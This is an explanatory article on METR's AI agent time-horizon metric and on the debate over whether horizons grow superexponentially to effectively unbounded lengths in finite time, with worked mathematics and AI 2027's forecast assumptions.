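# Whether AI agents reach effectively unbounded time horizons in finite time

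## What a time horizon measures and what an unbounded one would be

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length means how long a skilled human takes to do the task. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results, and continue until it submits an answer. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests the capabilities and dangers of AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR found in March 2025 that the time horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

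Forecasters have argued ever since about the shape of that curve. Some expect each doubling to come sooner than the last, until the length of a task no longer limits what an agent can do. Others expect the doublings to continue at the same pace or slow down. The disagreement matters because software development and AI research include projects that run for months, and the horizon is the most widely used way to estimate when AI could take them over.

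### How METR measures a horizon

In the full paper of the same title, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps of software work that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as choosing which of four files most likely holds a password. Ninety-seven come from a collection called HCAST and take from a minute to about thirty hours. In one of these, which takes 56 minutes, the worker writes a script that converts data from one format to another and has to infer the rules from examples. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are machine learning research problems of eight hours each. A program scores every task.

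METR then timed people doing the tasks. For the longer tasks it hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and paid bonuses for success and for speed. METR staff did the very short ones. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow worker from dominating the result. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length. Agents attempted each task about eight times, and METR scored each attempt as either a success or a failure.

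What remains is to fit a curve for each agent. Write *S* for the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a human *t* minutes. The curve is

logit *S* = *a* − *b* · log₂(*t*)

where logit *S* is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, ln(*S* / (1 − *S*)). The number *a* gives the log-odds on a one-minute task, and *b* is what each doubling of task length takes away from them. At a success rate of one half the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so *a* = *b* · log₂(*t*), and the horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes.

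Suppose the fit gives *a* = 3.6 and *b* = 0.6. Then *a*/*b* is 6, and the 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. On a 16-minute task the log-odds are 3.6 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, which is a success rate of 77%. On a 256-minute task they are −1.2, or 23%. The curve also gives horizons for other success rates. This agent reaches 80% on tasks of about 13 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap, with 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. The two horizons had nearly identical doubling times.

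The straight line in log₂(*t*) rests on the assumption that increasing a task's length from one minute to two adds exactly as much difficulty for an agent as increasing it from eight hours to sixteen. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxes this assumption.

### Why human time, and whose

How long a task takes humans is a good guide to how difficult it is for agents. When Kwa and colleagues averaged success rates over all their models, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks. But among tasks of the same length, agents do worse on "messy" ones, for instance those where a mistake cannot be undone or the surroundings keep changing.

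David Rein, who co-wrote the paper, explained the reasoning in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). Harder benchmarks usually consist of questions that fewer people can answer. By that standard, models that solve olympiad mathematics seem extremely capable, yet they could still fail at errands not much harder than booking a flight. METR wanted to remove expertise from the comparison by giving each task to people who already had the expertise it required. Rein tentatively suggested that what remains is something closer to the number of actions a task requires.

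A collection of short tasks does not count as one long task. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task in this sense is hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

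METR measures task length using only successful human attempts, even though an expert's failure is also a sign of difficulty. Rein told Filan that a success shows a person can do the task in that time, whereas people may fail because they get bored, the equipment breaks, METR has misjudged their expertise, or they quit early to move on to a task that pays a bonus. Excluding failures does make tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the failed attempts, horizons were 28–47% longer, or about half a doubling. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the convention matters little in a dispute about the speed of growth.

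A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the work takes people, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

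The people METR times are new to the material, like a freelance contractor in the first week, so a task rated at two hours may take far less time for someone who knows the project. Time horizons also differ by kind of work. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) puts horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. An unbounded horizon in software would therefore not by itself imply one in any other kind of work.

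### The trend of March 2025 and the shapes growth can take

The doubling time is the calendar time in which the longest horizon among available agents doubles. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Over that period the horizon rose from seconds to just under an hour, with a doubling time of 212 days (95% confidence interval 171 to 249 days). They trusted this slope more than any single horizon, because a set of tasks that is too easy or too hard shifts all the models' measured horizons together. If the trend held, agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

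If the doubling time is constant, the horizon grows exponentially and is finite at every date. Growth is subexponential if doubling times lengthen and superexponential if they shrink. Some superexponential growth makes the horizon infinite at a definite date, which is called finite-time divergence. For example, if doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, with each taking half as long as the one before, the whole infinite series takes two years, and the horizon becomes infinite at that point. If the *n*th doubling instead takes 12/*n* months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), doubling times also keep shrinking, but their total grows without limit, so the horizon stays finite at every date. Evidence that doubling times are shrinking is therefore not enough to show that the horizon will become infinite at a definite date.

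The data available in March 2025 could not settle the matter. An exponential fitted very well, while a hyperbola, which diverges at a finite date, fitted badly. With only twelve frontier models to fit, Kwa and colleagues declined to try curves with more parameters. Early on, a plain exponential is nearly indistinguishable from a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially, and from a curve that later flattens out.

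Later measurements show faster growth. In September 2025, Rein told Filan that a four-month doubling time had described models since 2024 better than the seven-month one. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Faster growth does not necessarily mean that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Rein guessed, with very low confidence, that growth had switched to a shorter doubling time and was still exponential.

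### Infinite and effectively unbounded

In the fitted curve, the horizon 2^(*a*/*b*) grows without limit as *b* falls towards zero while *a* stays positive. An infinite horizon means that extra length no longer lowers the agent's success rate, or at least never pushes it below one half. The agent can still fail often. If it succeeded at 60% of tasks of every length, from a minute to a century, it would have an infinite 50% horizon and no 80% horizon at all. Kwa and colleagues take artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be a system that can do every task human experts can. They point out that if it does so with a success rate of at least *X*%, its *X*% horizon is infinite by definition.

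Nobody could observe an unbounded time horizon, since nobody can time people on tasks of unlimited length. METR already calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Long but finite horizons are also ambiguous. Most work that lasts for months involves other people, and METR points out that a three-year horizon might mean doing a three-year project with a manager's regular feedback or doing it entirely alone. METR's tasks include no such interaction, so results on them can't distinguish between the two.

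A finite time horizon is effectively unbounded once it is longer than any task humans set, because task length then no longer limits what the agent can do. A working life of forty years at 2,000 hours a year, or 80,000 hours, is a generous estimate of the longest such task. That is about 16 doublings above one hour, which would take about nine and a half years at seven months per doubling.

Plain exponential growth also reaches an effectively unbounded horizon eventually. The shape of the curve determines how long it takes to get from one horizon to the next. Going from a one-month horizon to a forty-year horizon takes about nine doublings, or five years at a constant seven months per doubling. If the doublings instead start at seven months from the one-hour horizon and each takes 10% less time than the one before, the same stretch takes about 20 months, and all the doublings beyond it, however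 many, fit into roughly one more year. This matters to forecasters, who have to choose a milestone threshold, the horizon they take to mark an event such as the full automation of coding. With a constant doubling time, choosing ten years instead of one month moves the predicted date by about four years. If doubling times shrink fast enough, the choice has very little effect on the date.

### Two reasons doublings might shrink

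Inherent acceleration is superexponential growth that would occur even if AI did nothing to speed up AI research. The main argument for it in the METR paper works backwards from the end point: if AGI ever arrives, the horizon will be infinite on that day, and a curve that gets there must at some stage have outrun an exponential. METR calls this a good argument but adds that there is little data on how strongly the curve will bend. In one prominent forecasting model, that single parameter can move the arrival of an Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. (An Automated Coder is an AI for which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.)

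Feedback acceleration comes from AI improving AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable systems supply more research labour, the labour raises the total research effort, and the effort produces more capable systems. The loop can stall if any of these steps is weak. For example, extra labour may achieve little if researchers lack computing power for experiments. Kwa and colleagues thought substantial automation of AI research was likely once horizons reached tens of hours. If so, the loop would not have affected most of the measurements up to 2025.

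The feedback loop and any tendency of later doublings to be easier in themselves are hard to tell apart from a graph, since both bend the curve upwards. But a shortage of computing power for experiments would stall the feedback loop without affecting how easy later doublings are in themselves.

### The rival claims

Forecasters who expect an effectively unbounded horizon by a definite date hold that each doubling is easier than the last, because fewer new skills remain to be learned. In their view, an agent that can plan a month of work, notice when it has gone wrong and recover already has most of the skills that a year of work requires. They also expect research done by AI to shorten the doubling time further. The date of a milestone would then hardly depend on whether it requires a horizon of a month or ten years, because the horizon would grow from one to the other quickly.

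Their opponents hold that later doublings are no easier, and may be harder. A longer task offers more chances to fail, and the failures may get worse. METR expects that an agent needing half as many human interventions would fail in more complex ways, and that each intervention would take more human labour. Other opponents attribute the trend to growth in spending and computing power. The computing power used to train the most impressive language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025, and Rein told Filan that growth in these inputs might simply be the cause of the growth in horizons. If so, the doublings continue as long as companies can keep multiplying their spending, and each takes longer when money or chips run short. The horizon stays finite at every date, and a forecaster who raises the milestone threshold has to add years to the forecast.

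## The first arguments for growth faster than an exponential, March 2025

The two main arguments for inherent acceleration both date from March 2025, when METR published its trend. The argument from definition starts from an AI that matches professionals at tasks of every length and infers the shape the curve must have had to get there. The argument from skills instead derives the curve's shape from what agents still have to learn. Both arguments lead to a curve that bends upwards, so they are easy to confuse, but only the argument from skills gives a reason to expect AGI sooner.

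### The argument from definition

METR briefly argues in its paper that AGI has an infinite horizon by definition, so if anyone builds it, the curve will have an asymptote (a date towards which it climbs without limit) on the day of deployment. Such a system only has to do what people can do, however long that takes them, so it need not be arbitrarily capable.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who was then finishing the forecast AI 2027, argued this more strongly when the paper appeared. He used the AI researcher Richard Ngo's 2023 idea of a "t-AGI", an AI that can do basically everything professionals can do in time *t* or less, just as well and more cheaply. A one-hour AGI matches them on an hour's work, and full AGI is a t-AGI for every *t*. Kokotajlo asked his readers to imagine an AI that does ten-year tasks almost perfectly but can't do 160-year tasks. He found it hard to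 believe that the four doublings between them would take another two years of progress. At some point, he thought, the AI must jump straight to full AGI.

The argument has three steps:

1. An AI at least as good as professionals at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon.
2. A horizon that grows exponentially is finite at every date.
3. So if anyone ever builds such an AI, the horizon must at some stage have grown faster than exponentially.

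Step 2 is simple arithmetic, but whether step 1 is true depends on how "time horizon" is defined.

A t-AGI has to do as well as people, whereas METR's horizon depends only on the agent's own success rate. Suppose professionals succeed at 90% of day-long tasks, 60% of year-long tasks and 30% of ten-year tasks, and an AI matches them exactly. That AI is a t-AGI for all three lengths, but its 50% horizon is between one and ten years.

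In METR's data, people succeed less often on longer tasks. METR paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task, but their time horizon, calculated the same way as for models, was about an hour and a half. METR considers this figure artificially low because its payments encouraged people to give up early and move on to other tasks. Still, an AI that only equalled people would share whatever part of the decline is real. METR's passage avoids this problem by requiring a success rate of at least *X*% on everything experts can do, but that is harder than matching professionals.

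The curve that best fits the measurements may also depend on how the time horizon is defined. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that a horizon defined relative to human performance is probably growing hyperbolically, which would make it infinite at a finite date, while METR's horizon at a fixed success rate is probably growing exponentially.

### Very long tasks

For the longest tasks, the time a human takes is not a good measure of difficulty. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, after many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed. METR bases a task's length only on successful attempts, so it would count this as a seven-year task. But no mathematician could have counted on proving the theorem in seven years. A comparable problem might take one person a year and another 25, and everyone else might never solve it. An AI that failed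 to solve it would not have fallen short of what people can reliably do.

This convention also makes a very long horizon more impressive than it sounds. An agent with a ten-year horizon on METR's measure would complete half of the tasks that took successful people ten years. Most people who attempt such tasks may never finish them, so this agent would probably count as AGI even though its horizon is finite. Exponential growth is enough to reach a ten-year horizon. Ten working years, or 20,000 hours, is a little over 14 doublings above one hour, and at the March 2025 trend of one doubling every seven months, agents would get there in mid-2033.

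Length also combines two kinds of difficulty. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* points out that a task can take people longer because the solution is harder to see or because there are more steps. METR's eight-hour tasks, such as making a program that simulates trading run thirty times faster, differ in both respects from its three-second ones, such as picking out a shell script from four file names. If agents fail at long tasks because they can't see the solution, a sufficiently intelligent agent would succeed at every length and step 1 would hold. If they fail because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake they can't undo, the horizon stays finite unless that chance falls to zero.

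METR's formula gives a horizon of 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes, where *b* reflects how much harder a task becomes for the agent each time its length doubles. With *a* fixed at 3.6, halving *b* from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the horizon from 64 minutes to 68 hours. Halving it again gives about 280,000 hours, or more than three working lives. Even that horizon is finite, and it remains finite as long as *b* is above zero.

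The outcome depends on how *b* falls:

- If *b* halves every year, the exponent *a*/*b* doubles every year. The horizon grows much faster than exponentially and soon exceeds any task humans set, but it never becomes infinite.
- If *b* falls in a straight line to zero, the horizon becomes infinite on the day *b* gets there.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI that speeds up AI research, discusses growth that is faster than exponential but does not become infinite in finite time, and calls this class important but neglected. Such growth is enough for an effectively unbounded horizon, so step 1 can fail without giving much support to those who expect slow progress.

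### Why the definition gives no earlier date

Even if step 1 holds, the conclusion still depends on someone building AGI. The definition rules out only an exponential that lasts forever together with AGI at a finite date. Someone who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive can give a permanent exponential a probability of at most 10%, but the definition also allows someone to be 80% sure that the exponential is permanent and give AGI at most 20%.

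Critics therefore say the argument begs the question, and they are right if it is offered as evidence of acceleration. If no exponential can reach AGI, the trend might speed up, or AGI might equally be unachievable on the current trajectory. To prefer the first reading, a forecaster must already be confident, for other reasons, that AGI is coming.

The definition also doesn't bring any forecast forward. Suppose a forecaster expected AGI at a one-month horizon, which METR's central estimate put in late 2029. If she now accepts that AGI requires an infinite horizon, she has added a requirement, so her date should stay the same or move later. A forecaster who never thought an exponential could reach AGI has learned nothing new. The definition doesn't determine when growth stops being exponential, either. The horizon could double every seven months until 2040 and then become infinite with the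 release of a single system.

Kokotajlo suggested that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a shrink factor of 0.9, and reported that he and the forecaster Eli Lifland had calculated that this would lead to AGI in 2028. If the first doubling takes *D* months and the shrink factor is *r*, all the doublings together take *D*/(1 − *r*) months. With a first doubling of seven months from early 2025, a shrink factor of 0.9 gives 70 months and an infinite horizon around the end of 2030. A factor of 0.8 gives 35 months and a date in early 2028. A factor of 0.9 also gives 2028 if the first doubling takes four months, or if AGI is assumed to arrive when the horizon reaches about one month.

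The definition doesn't determine which factor is right. METR's researchers were sympathetic to Kokotajlo's reasoning, but they left superexponential forecasts out of the paper because choosing between 10% and 20% would have depended heavily on prior beliefs.

In the discussion that followed, Kokotajlo conceded much of the argument. He now thought one could define the horizon either so that the trend must eventually grow faster than an exponential, or so that some unknown finite horizon matches the best humans and therefore counts as AGI. He became less convinced by the argument from definition and more interested in the idea that going from 1 to 10 hours is inherently harder than going from 1 to 10 years.

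### The argument from skills

On an exponential trend, a time horizon takes as long to grow from 1 to 10 hours as from 1 to 10 years, since both are tenfold increases, or about 3.3 doublings. Kokotajlo argued that the later increase should be faster. If an agent succeeds at tasks below a certain length and fails above it, he reasoned, it must lack some skill that matters only for the longer tasks. Humans have only finitely many skills that AIs lack, and most of these first become important at short task lengths, because an hour's work requires many abilities that six minutes' work doesn't, while ten days' work requires few that one day's doesn't. Kokotajlo guessed that tasks longer than a few years require no new skills. If AIs learn skills at a constant rate, each doubling then takes less time than the last.

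Suppose, with invented numbers, that going from one hour to two requires 70 new skills, that each later doubling requires 10% fewer than the one before, and that AIs learn ten skills a month. The doublings then take 7 months, 6.3 months, 5.7 months and so on. The skills add up to 70/(1 − 0.9), or 700, so after 70 months AIs have them all and match people on tasks of any length.

The process must end because the number of skills is finite. At ten a month, agents learn 700 skills in 70 months, whichever task lengths the skills belong to. The curve bends upwards along the way because fewer new skills are needed at longer task lengths. If half of the 700 mattered only for tasks of more than a year, agents would still finish on the same date, but doublings would become slower after the one-year mark before the last skills were learned. A forecaster who accepts that the number of skills is finite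 but doubts that fewer are needed at longer lengths should therefore expect the process to end, but not to accelerate steadily.

Some evidence supports the idea that the important skills are general. In March 2025, METR attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. Early models often repeated failed actions, and later ones did so much less. An agent that has learned to recover from mistakes can use that ability on a task of any length. But METR also said that the fast growth since 2024 might reflect a one-time gain from training models to take many actions in sequence, in which case growth would slow once the easy improvements ran out. On balance, METR thought such training was more likely to speed up the trend.

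The assumption of a finite list is harder to defend for skills that come in degrees. Kokotajlo agreed that many skills do, but thought this made little difference. However, it matters a lot if longer tasks keep requiring a higher degree of skill. Accuracy is an example, since an error rate that is tolerable over a day may ruin a year's work. An agent would then never finish learning to be accurate, so it would never complete the list.

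The constant rate of learning is also a simplification. Kokotajlo expected progress to slow as computing power and data became too expensive to keep scaling up, and to speed up as AI took over more of AI research, but he left both effects out of the argument.

### Whether planning carries over to larger projects

Steve Newman, a software engineer who helped create Google Docs and writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, disputes that larger projects require few new skills. In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, published in autumn 2025, he discussed a draft forecast that an agent able to break down problems, plan and correct its errors could move through longer horizons very quickly by reusing those abilities. He compared this claim with two of his own projects.

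The first version of what became Google Docs took three people about four months, or roughly one person-year. Each built a part, they fixed problems as they arose, and they could keep the whole system in their heads. Scalyr, a company Newman founded in 2011, spent ten years and about 100 person-years building a system to analyse records from complex web applications. It ran on thousands of servers, so fixing faults one at a time was unsustainable. Engineers had to find a pattern in a month of incidents, then find one change that would eliminate a whole category of fault. When the largest customer left, the team spent months working out what its real advantage was and then years building on it. Newman thinks he could not have done this in 2005, and that the habits that worked on the earlier project would often have got in the way.

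Two projects led by one engineer are weak evidence about how skills are distributed. Going from one person-year to 100 takes nearly seven doublings, and the argument from skills predicts fewer new skills per doubling, but still some. Scalyr also differed in team size, so its difficulties may have come from coordinating dozens of people rather than from the length of the work.

Newman's account of how he learned is a more serious problem for the argument. His judgement came from years of experience, much of it with that particular system, and he notes that current AIs don't learn continuously like this. If some skills can only be learned on very long projects, an agent gets few chances to practise them and waits a long time to find out whether it succeeded. Learning would then slow down at the project lengths where Kokotajlo's argument requires it to keep pace.

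Feedback and teamwork also complicate the comparison. People rarely do months of software work without feedback. A manager who reviews a project every week catches mistakes that the engineer would otherwise carry forward for the rest of the year. So the fact that people complete year-long projects doesn't show that any of them could do so alone. An agent with the same support might need fewer skills than Newman's list suggests, and one working alone might need skills that no single person has. METR expects working with or against others to make tasks harder, because an agent would have to coordinate in real time and predict what the others will do.

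The disagreement has a large effect on dates. Newman argues that software engineering won't be fully automated until AIs can handle projects of 100 person-years. He counts about 16 doublings from the two-hour horizon of autumn 2025 to that threshold. At seven months per doubling, AIs would reach it around the start of 2035, and at four months, in the early 2030s. He would add a few more years to get from a 50% success rate to full competence. If Kokotajlo is right, most of those doublings will be short, so the choice of threshold has little effect on the date.

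The threshold for automating AI research may be much lower. A reader of Second Thoughts who works on language models replied that in his experience the average research project lasts three to four months, and that even major ones rarely last more than nine months and are easy to divide up. AI research could therefore be automated early even if Newman's objection is right about large software systems.

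### Splitting long projects into short ones

An agent that can do a week's work might not need to learn how to do a year's, because it could divide the work into week-long pieces and give each one to a copy of itself. By 2026 this had begun to look realistic for some software. In April of that year, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) predicted 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026. This prediction applies to reasonably difficult tasks that require few new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, thinks horizons on these tasks are already growing superexponentially, because an agent that is general enough and recovers from its errors can keep working indefinitely.

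A reader commenting at Redwood Research argued more generally that once agents pass some horizon of *T* hours, an orchestrating agent should be able to split a project of any length into *T*-hour pieces, and the horizon for well-specified tasks should then "just go vertical". The reader weakly guessed that eight-hour pieces would be enough for most tasks.

Someone has to divide the project, however, and revise the plan as the work goes on. Suppose this planning takes a skilled person 5% of the project's total time and can't itself be divided. An agent with an eight-hour horizon could then manage projects of 160 hours, and one with a 16-hour horizon could manage 320. Splitting multiplies every horizon by 20, which moves the curve up by about four doublings without changing its shape. Suppose instead that each doubling of the project adds only one hour of planning, starting from none for a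 one-hour project. The eight-hour agent could manage 256 hours and the 16-hour agent about 65,000, or more than 30 working years. The horizon rises nearly vertically only if planning grows much more slowly than the project.

In Second Thoughts, Newman gives a reason to think that splitting a large project among agents often doesn't work. An engineer who finishes one piece learns something about the rest, such as a better way to test the code or an oddity in the data. Twenty such hints may eventually lead to a new approach to the whole project. If a separate agent does each piece and then discards its memory, no agent accumulates the hints. Splitting also requires some way to catch the pieces that fail, so it suits work that a program can check.

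Long projects that split cleanly are also poor examples of long tasks in METR's sense, since METR counts a thousand independent one-hour problems as one-hour work. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises a similar objection to Greenblatt's examples, attributing the agents' success partly to how easily the tasks can be divided and delegated. The commenter expects less impressive results on work that would be hard to hand to a huge team of people who know little about the project. By a stricter definition, the horizon on Greenblatt's tasks might be a few days or a week instead of months or a year. The commenter still takes recent progress as evidence for shorter timelines.

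### Work trials and test tasks

Employers often hire people for years after a week's trial, because people who do well for a week tend to do well over many months. This is probably part of why the argument from skills seems so natural. But the same inference fails for AIs. By late 2025 they could pass many work trials but do far fewer of the jobs. They also did very well on short intelligence tests, which have some correlation with career success in people but were almost no guide to economic usefulness in AIs. A person who can plan a week can usually plan a year, but those two abilities need not go together in agents, which have a different mix of abilities.

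The comparison undermines the use of human careers as evidence that the skills for short work carry over to long work. It doesn't show that the agents failed because the work was long. A job also requires knowing the organisation, dealing with colleagues and often using visual software, and an agent may fail at any of these within the first hour.

METR's day-long tasks look more like work trials than like an ordinary day in a job, and week-long test tasks probably will too. In an experiment described in its paper, METR timed its own staff and outside contractors on a few real issues from its software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. One repair took a member of staff five minutes and a contractor 81. Since METR bases its task lengths on people who are new to the material, an agent might need a measured horizon of ten hours or more to do what an employee does in two. The ratio should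 shrink for longer projects, where learning the material takes a smaller share of the time, but the tests would still lack colleagues and changing requirements.

The gap between measured horizons and real work affects when any acceleration would begin. Suppose that agents which can do a real week's work, 40 hours, need only slight changes to do a real year's work. By the time they can do that week's work, their measured horizon might be four months, or about 670 hours. A forecaster who expects acceleration to begin when the measured horizon reaches one week would then be early by four doublings. That is more than two years if each doubling takes seven months, or 16 months if each takes four.

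Some people who reject the argument from definition still find inherent acceleration plausible for this reason. They doubt that success on week-long test tasks would trigger the acceleration, but they expect that an AI able to do weeks of real work would need little more ability to do years of it. They are more confident of this for AI research than for other work, because projects inside AI companies seldom last much longer than a year and may be unusually easy to split into parts.

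## The AI 2027 forecast and its shrinking doublings, April to July 2025

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding at a leading company in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent within a year. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explain the coding date in a technical supplement, *Timelines Forecast*, which extends METR's trend up to the horizon they think an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. They give a 40–45% probability that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In that case the horizon would become infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, whatever the starting horizon.

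### The milestone and the horizon it requires

AI 2027 forecasts when the first superhuman coder will arrive. A company has one when 5% of its computing budget can run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. These tasks include carrying out experiments but not choosing them. This is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, which only has to replace a company's existing programmers at their current speed.

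The time-horizon model reaches a date in five steps:

1. Start from the longest 80% horizon METR had measured by March 2025, which was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Choose the 80% horizon that a superhuman coder needs.
3. Add up the doublings needed to get there, the first of which takes 4.5 months. This is a compromise between METR's seven months for 2019–2025 and the 3.5 months seen since 2024.
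4. Add about four months for the agents to become fast and cheap enough.
5. Shorten the wait to allow for AI speeding up research along the way, and take off about a month because companies have their models before the public does.

The simulation draws most of these quantities at random from ranges the forecasters chose. The first doubling, for instance, has an 80% chance of taking between 2.5 and 9 months.

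Lifland set the threshold at ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic, who worked at METR, set it at 1.5 months. Lifland thought six months of real work would be enough if the best programmers set the times. He raised this to ten years on METR's tasks because those tasks give better feedback than real work, and because METR times people who are new to the material. His 80% interval runs from one month to 1,200 years. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a blog post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, explains that Lifland thought an agent might need a horizon as long as 1,200 years on METR's tasks to manage a few months of real work. Jurkovic pointed out that METR's human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might outperform people at many coding tasks well before its horizon reached months.

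### Three shapes of growth

Lifland gave a 45% probability to doublings of constant length, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, and 10% to doublings that each take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. These probabilities cover only inherent acceleration because the model adds the effect of AI on research separately.

The forecast depends heavily on whether doubling times stay constant, shrink or grow. With the central estimates and no help from AI, constant doubling times lead to Jurkovic's threshold in 45 months and Lifland's in 73. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the thresholds are reached in 29 and 37 months. If each takes 10% more, they are reached in 71 and 168 months. The gap between the two thresholds is therefore 28 months when doubling times are constant, eight months when they shrink, and about eight years when they grow.

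Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons to take shrinking doublings seriously. First, horizons had doubled about twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period from 2019, although this comparison uses few models. Second, for people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one day to two. They weren't sure this carries over to AIs, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. They also noted that growth might slow if each longer horizon requires a lot of training on tasks of that length.

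The AI Futures Project put the case for shrinking doublings more strongly. It applied the skills argument to two increases in time horizon by roughly similar factors, from one second to one day and from one year to 100,000 years, and expected the second to require fewer new skills. The same post explains why long horizons are hard to train. Having an AI play a billion video games of ten hours each would take ten billion hours, whereas a company can easily give it a billion examples of predicting the next word. This difficulty grows with task length, so it counts against shrinking doublings unless skills learned on short tasks transfer to long ones.

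In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of Filan's podcast, Lifland described how he chose the numbers. He recalled thinking that growth should probably be superexponential, but he gave the exponential the same weight because he knew of little empirical support for his view and many people disagreed. The 10% reduction was an even cruder choice: "We'll just set it to 0.9, seems roughly reasonable." Unlike the length of the first doubling, it had no range.

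With Lifland's inputs, the time-horizon model gave a median of August 2027 for the superhuman coder and an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. His overall forecast, which allowed for things the model left out, had a median of 2030, and Jurkovic's had a median of 2028. Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch also contributed to the supplement, and Schwarz explains in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* why their median was 2033. So none of the forecasters expected the milestone as early as it happens in the story, though they all considered 2027 a real possibility.

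### How a fixed reduction leads to infinity

Let *D* again be the length of the first doubling and *r* the shrink factor. The doublings take *D*, *Dr*, *Dr*² and so on, and the first *n* of them take

*t* = *D*(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹) = *D*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*)

As *n* grows, *r*ⁿ shrinks towards zero. All the doublings together, infinitely many of them, therefore take

*T* = *D*/(1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.9, *T* is ten times *D*. To find the horizon at a time *t* before *T*, rewrite the sum as *t* = *T*(1 − *r*ⁿ), which gives *r*ⁿ = 1 − *t*/*T*. Taking logarithms, the number of doublings so far is *n* = −ln(1 − *t*/*T*)/ln(1/*r*). Each one multiplies the starting horizon *H*₀ by two, so

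*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ · (1 − *t*/*T*)^(−ln 2 / ln(1/*r*))

For *r* = 0.9 the exponent is about −6.6. As *t* approaches *T*, the bracket falls to zero and the horizon grows without limit.

When *r* is 0.9, each doubling takes a tenth of the time left until the horizon becomes unbounded, regardless of the horizon's current length. With 40 months left, the next doubling takes four months. That leaves 36 months, so the one after takes 3.6 months, and so on.

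Doublings that take *D*, *D*/2, *D*/3, *D*/4 and so on also get shorter, but their total time is *D* times the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than a half, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. AI 2027's curve diverges in finite time because each doubling is shorter than the last by the same percentage, whereas in this series the percentage reduction falls from 50% to 33% to 25% and so on.

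### When the threshold stops mattering

Suppose an agent starts with a one-hour horizon, the first doubling takes four months, and a working year has 2,000 hours, or about 167 per month. The table shows how many months the horizon takes to reach each threshold.

| Growth | 1 month | 1 year | 10 years | 1,000 years | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doublings | 30 | 44 | 57 | 84 | never |
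| *r* = 0.95 | 25 | 34 | 42 | 53 | 80 |
| *r* = 0.9 | 22 | 27 | 31 | 36 | 40 |
| *r* = 0.8 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Doublings of 40/10, 40/11, 40/12 … months | 23 | 31 | 37 | 47 | never |

A horizon of 1,000 years is about 12,000 times as long as one of a month. With constant doublings, reaching the longer horizon takes another four and a half years. With *r* = 0.9, it takes another 14 months, and all the doublings beyond 1,000 years fit into the four months after that. No threshold can therefore push the date past month 40, but the choice of threshold still matters somewhat, since 14 months is a long time in a forecast of 22.

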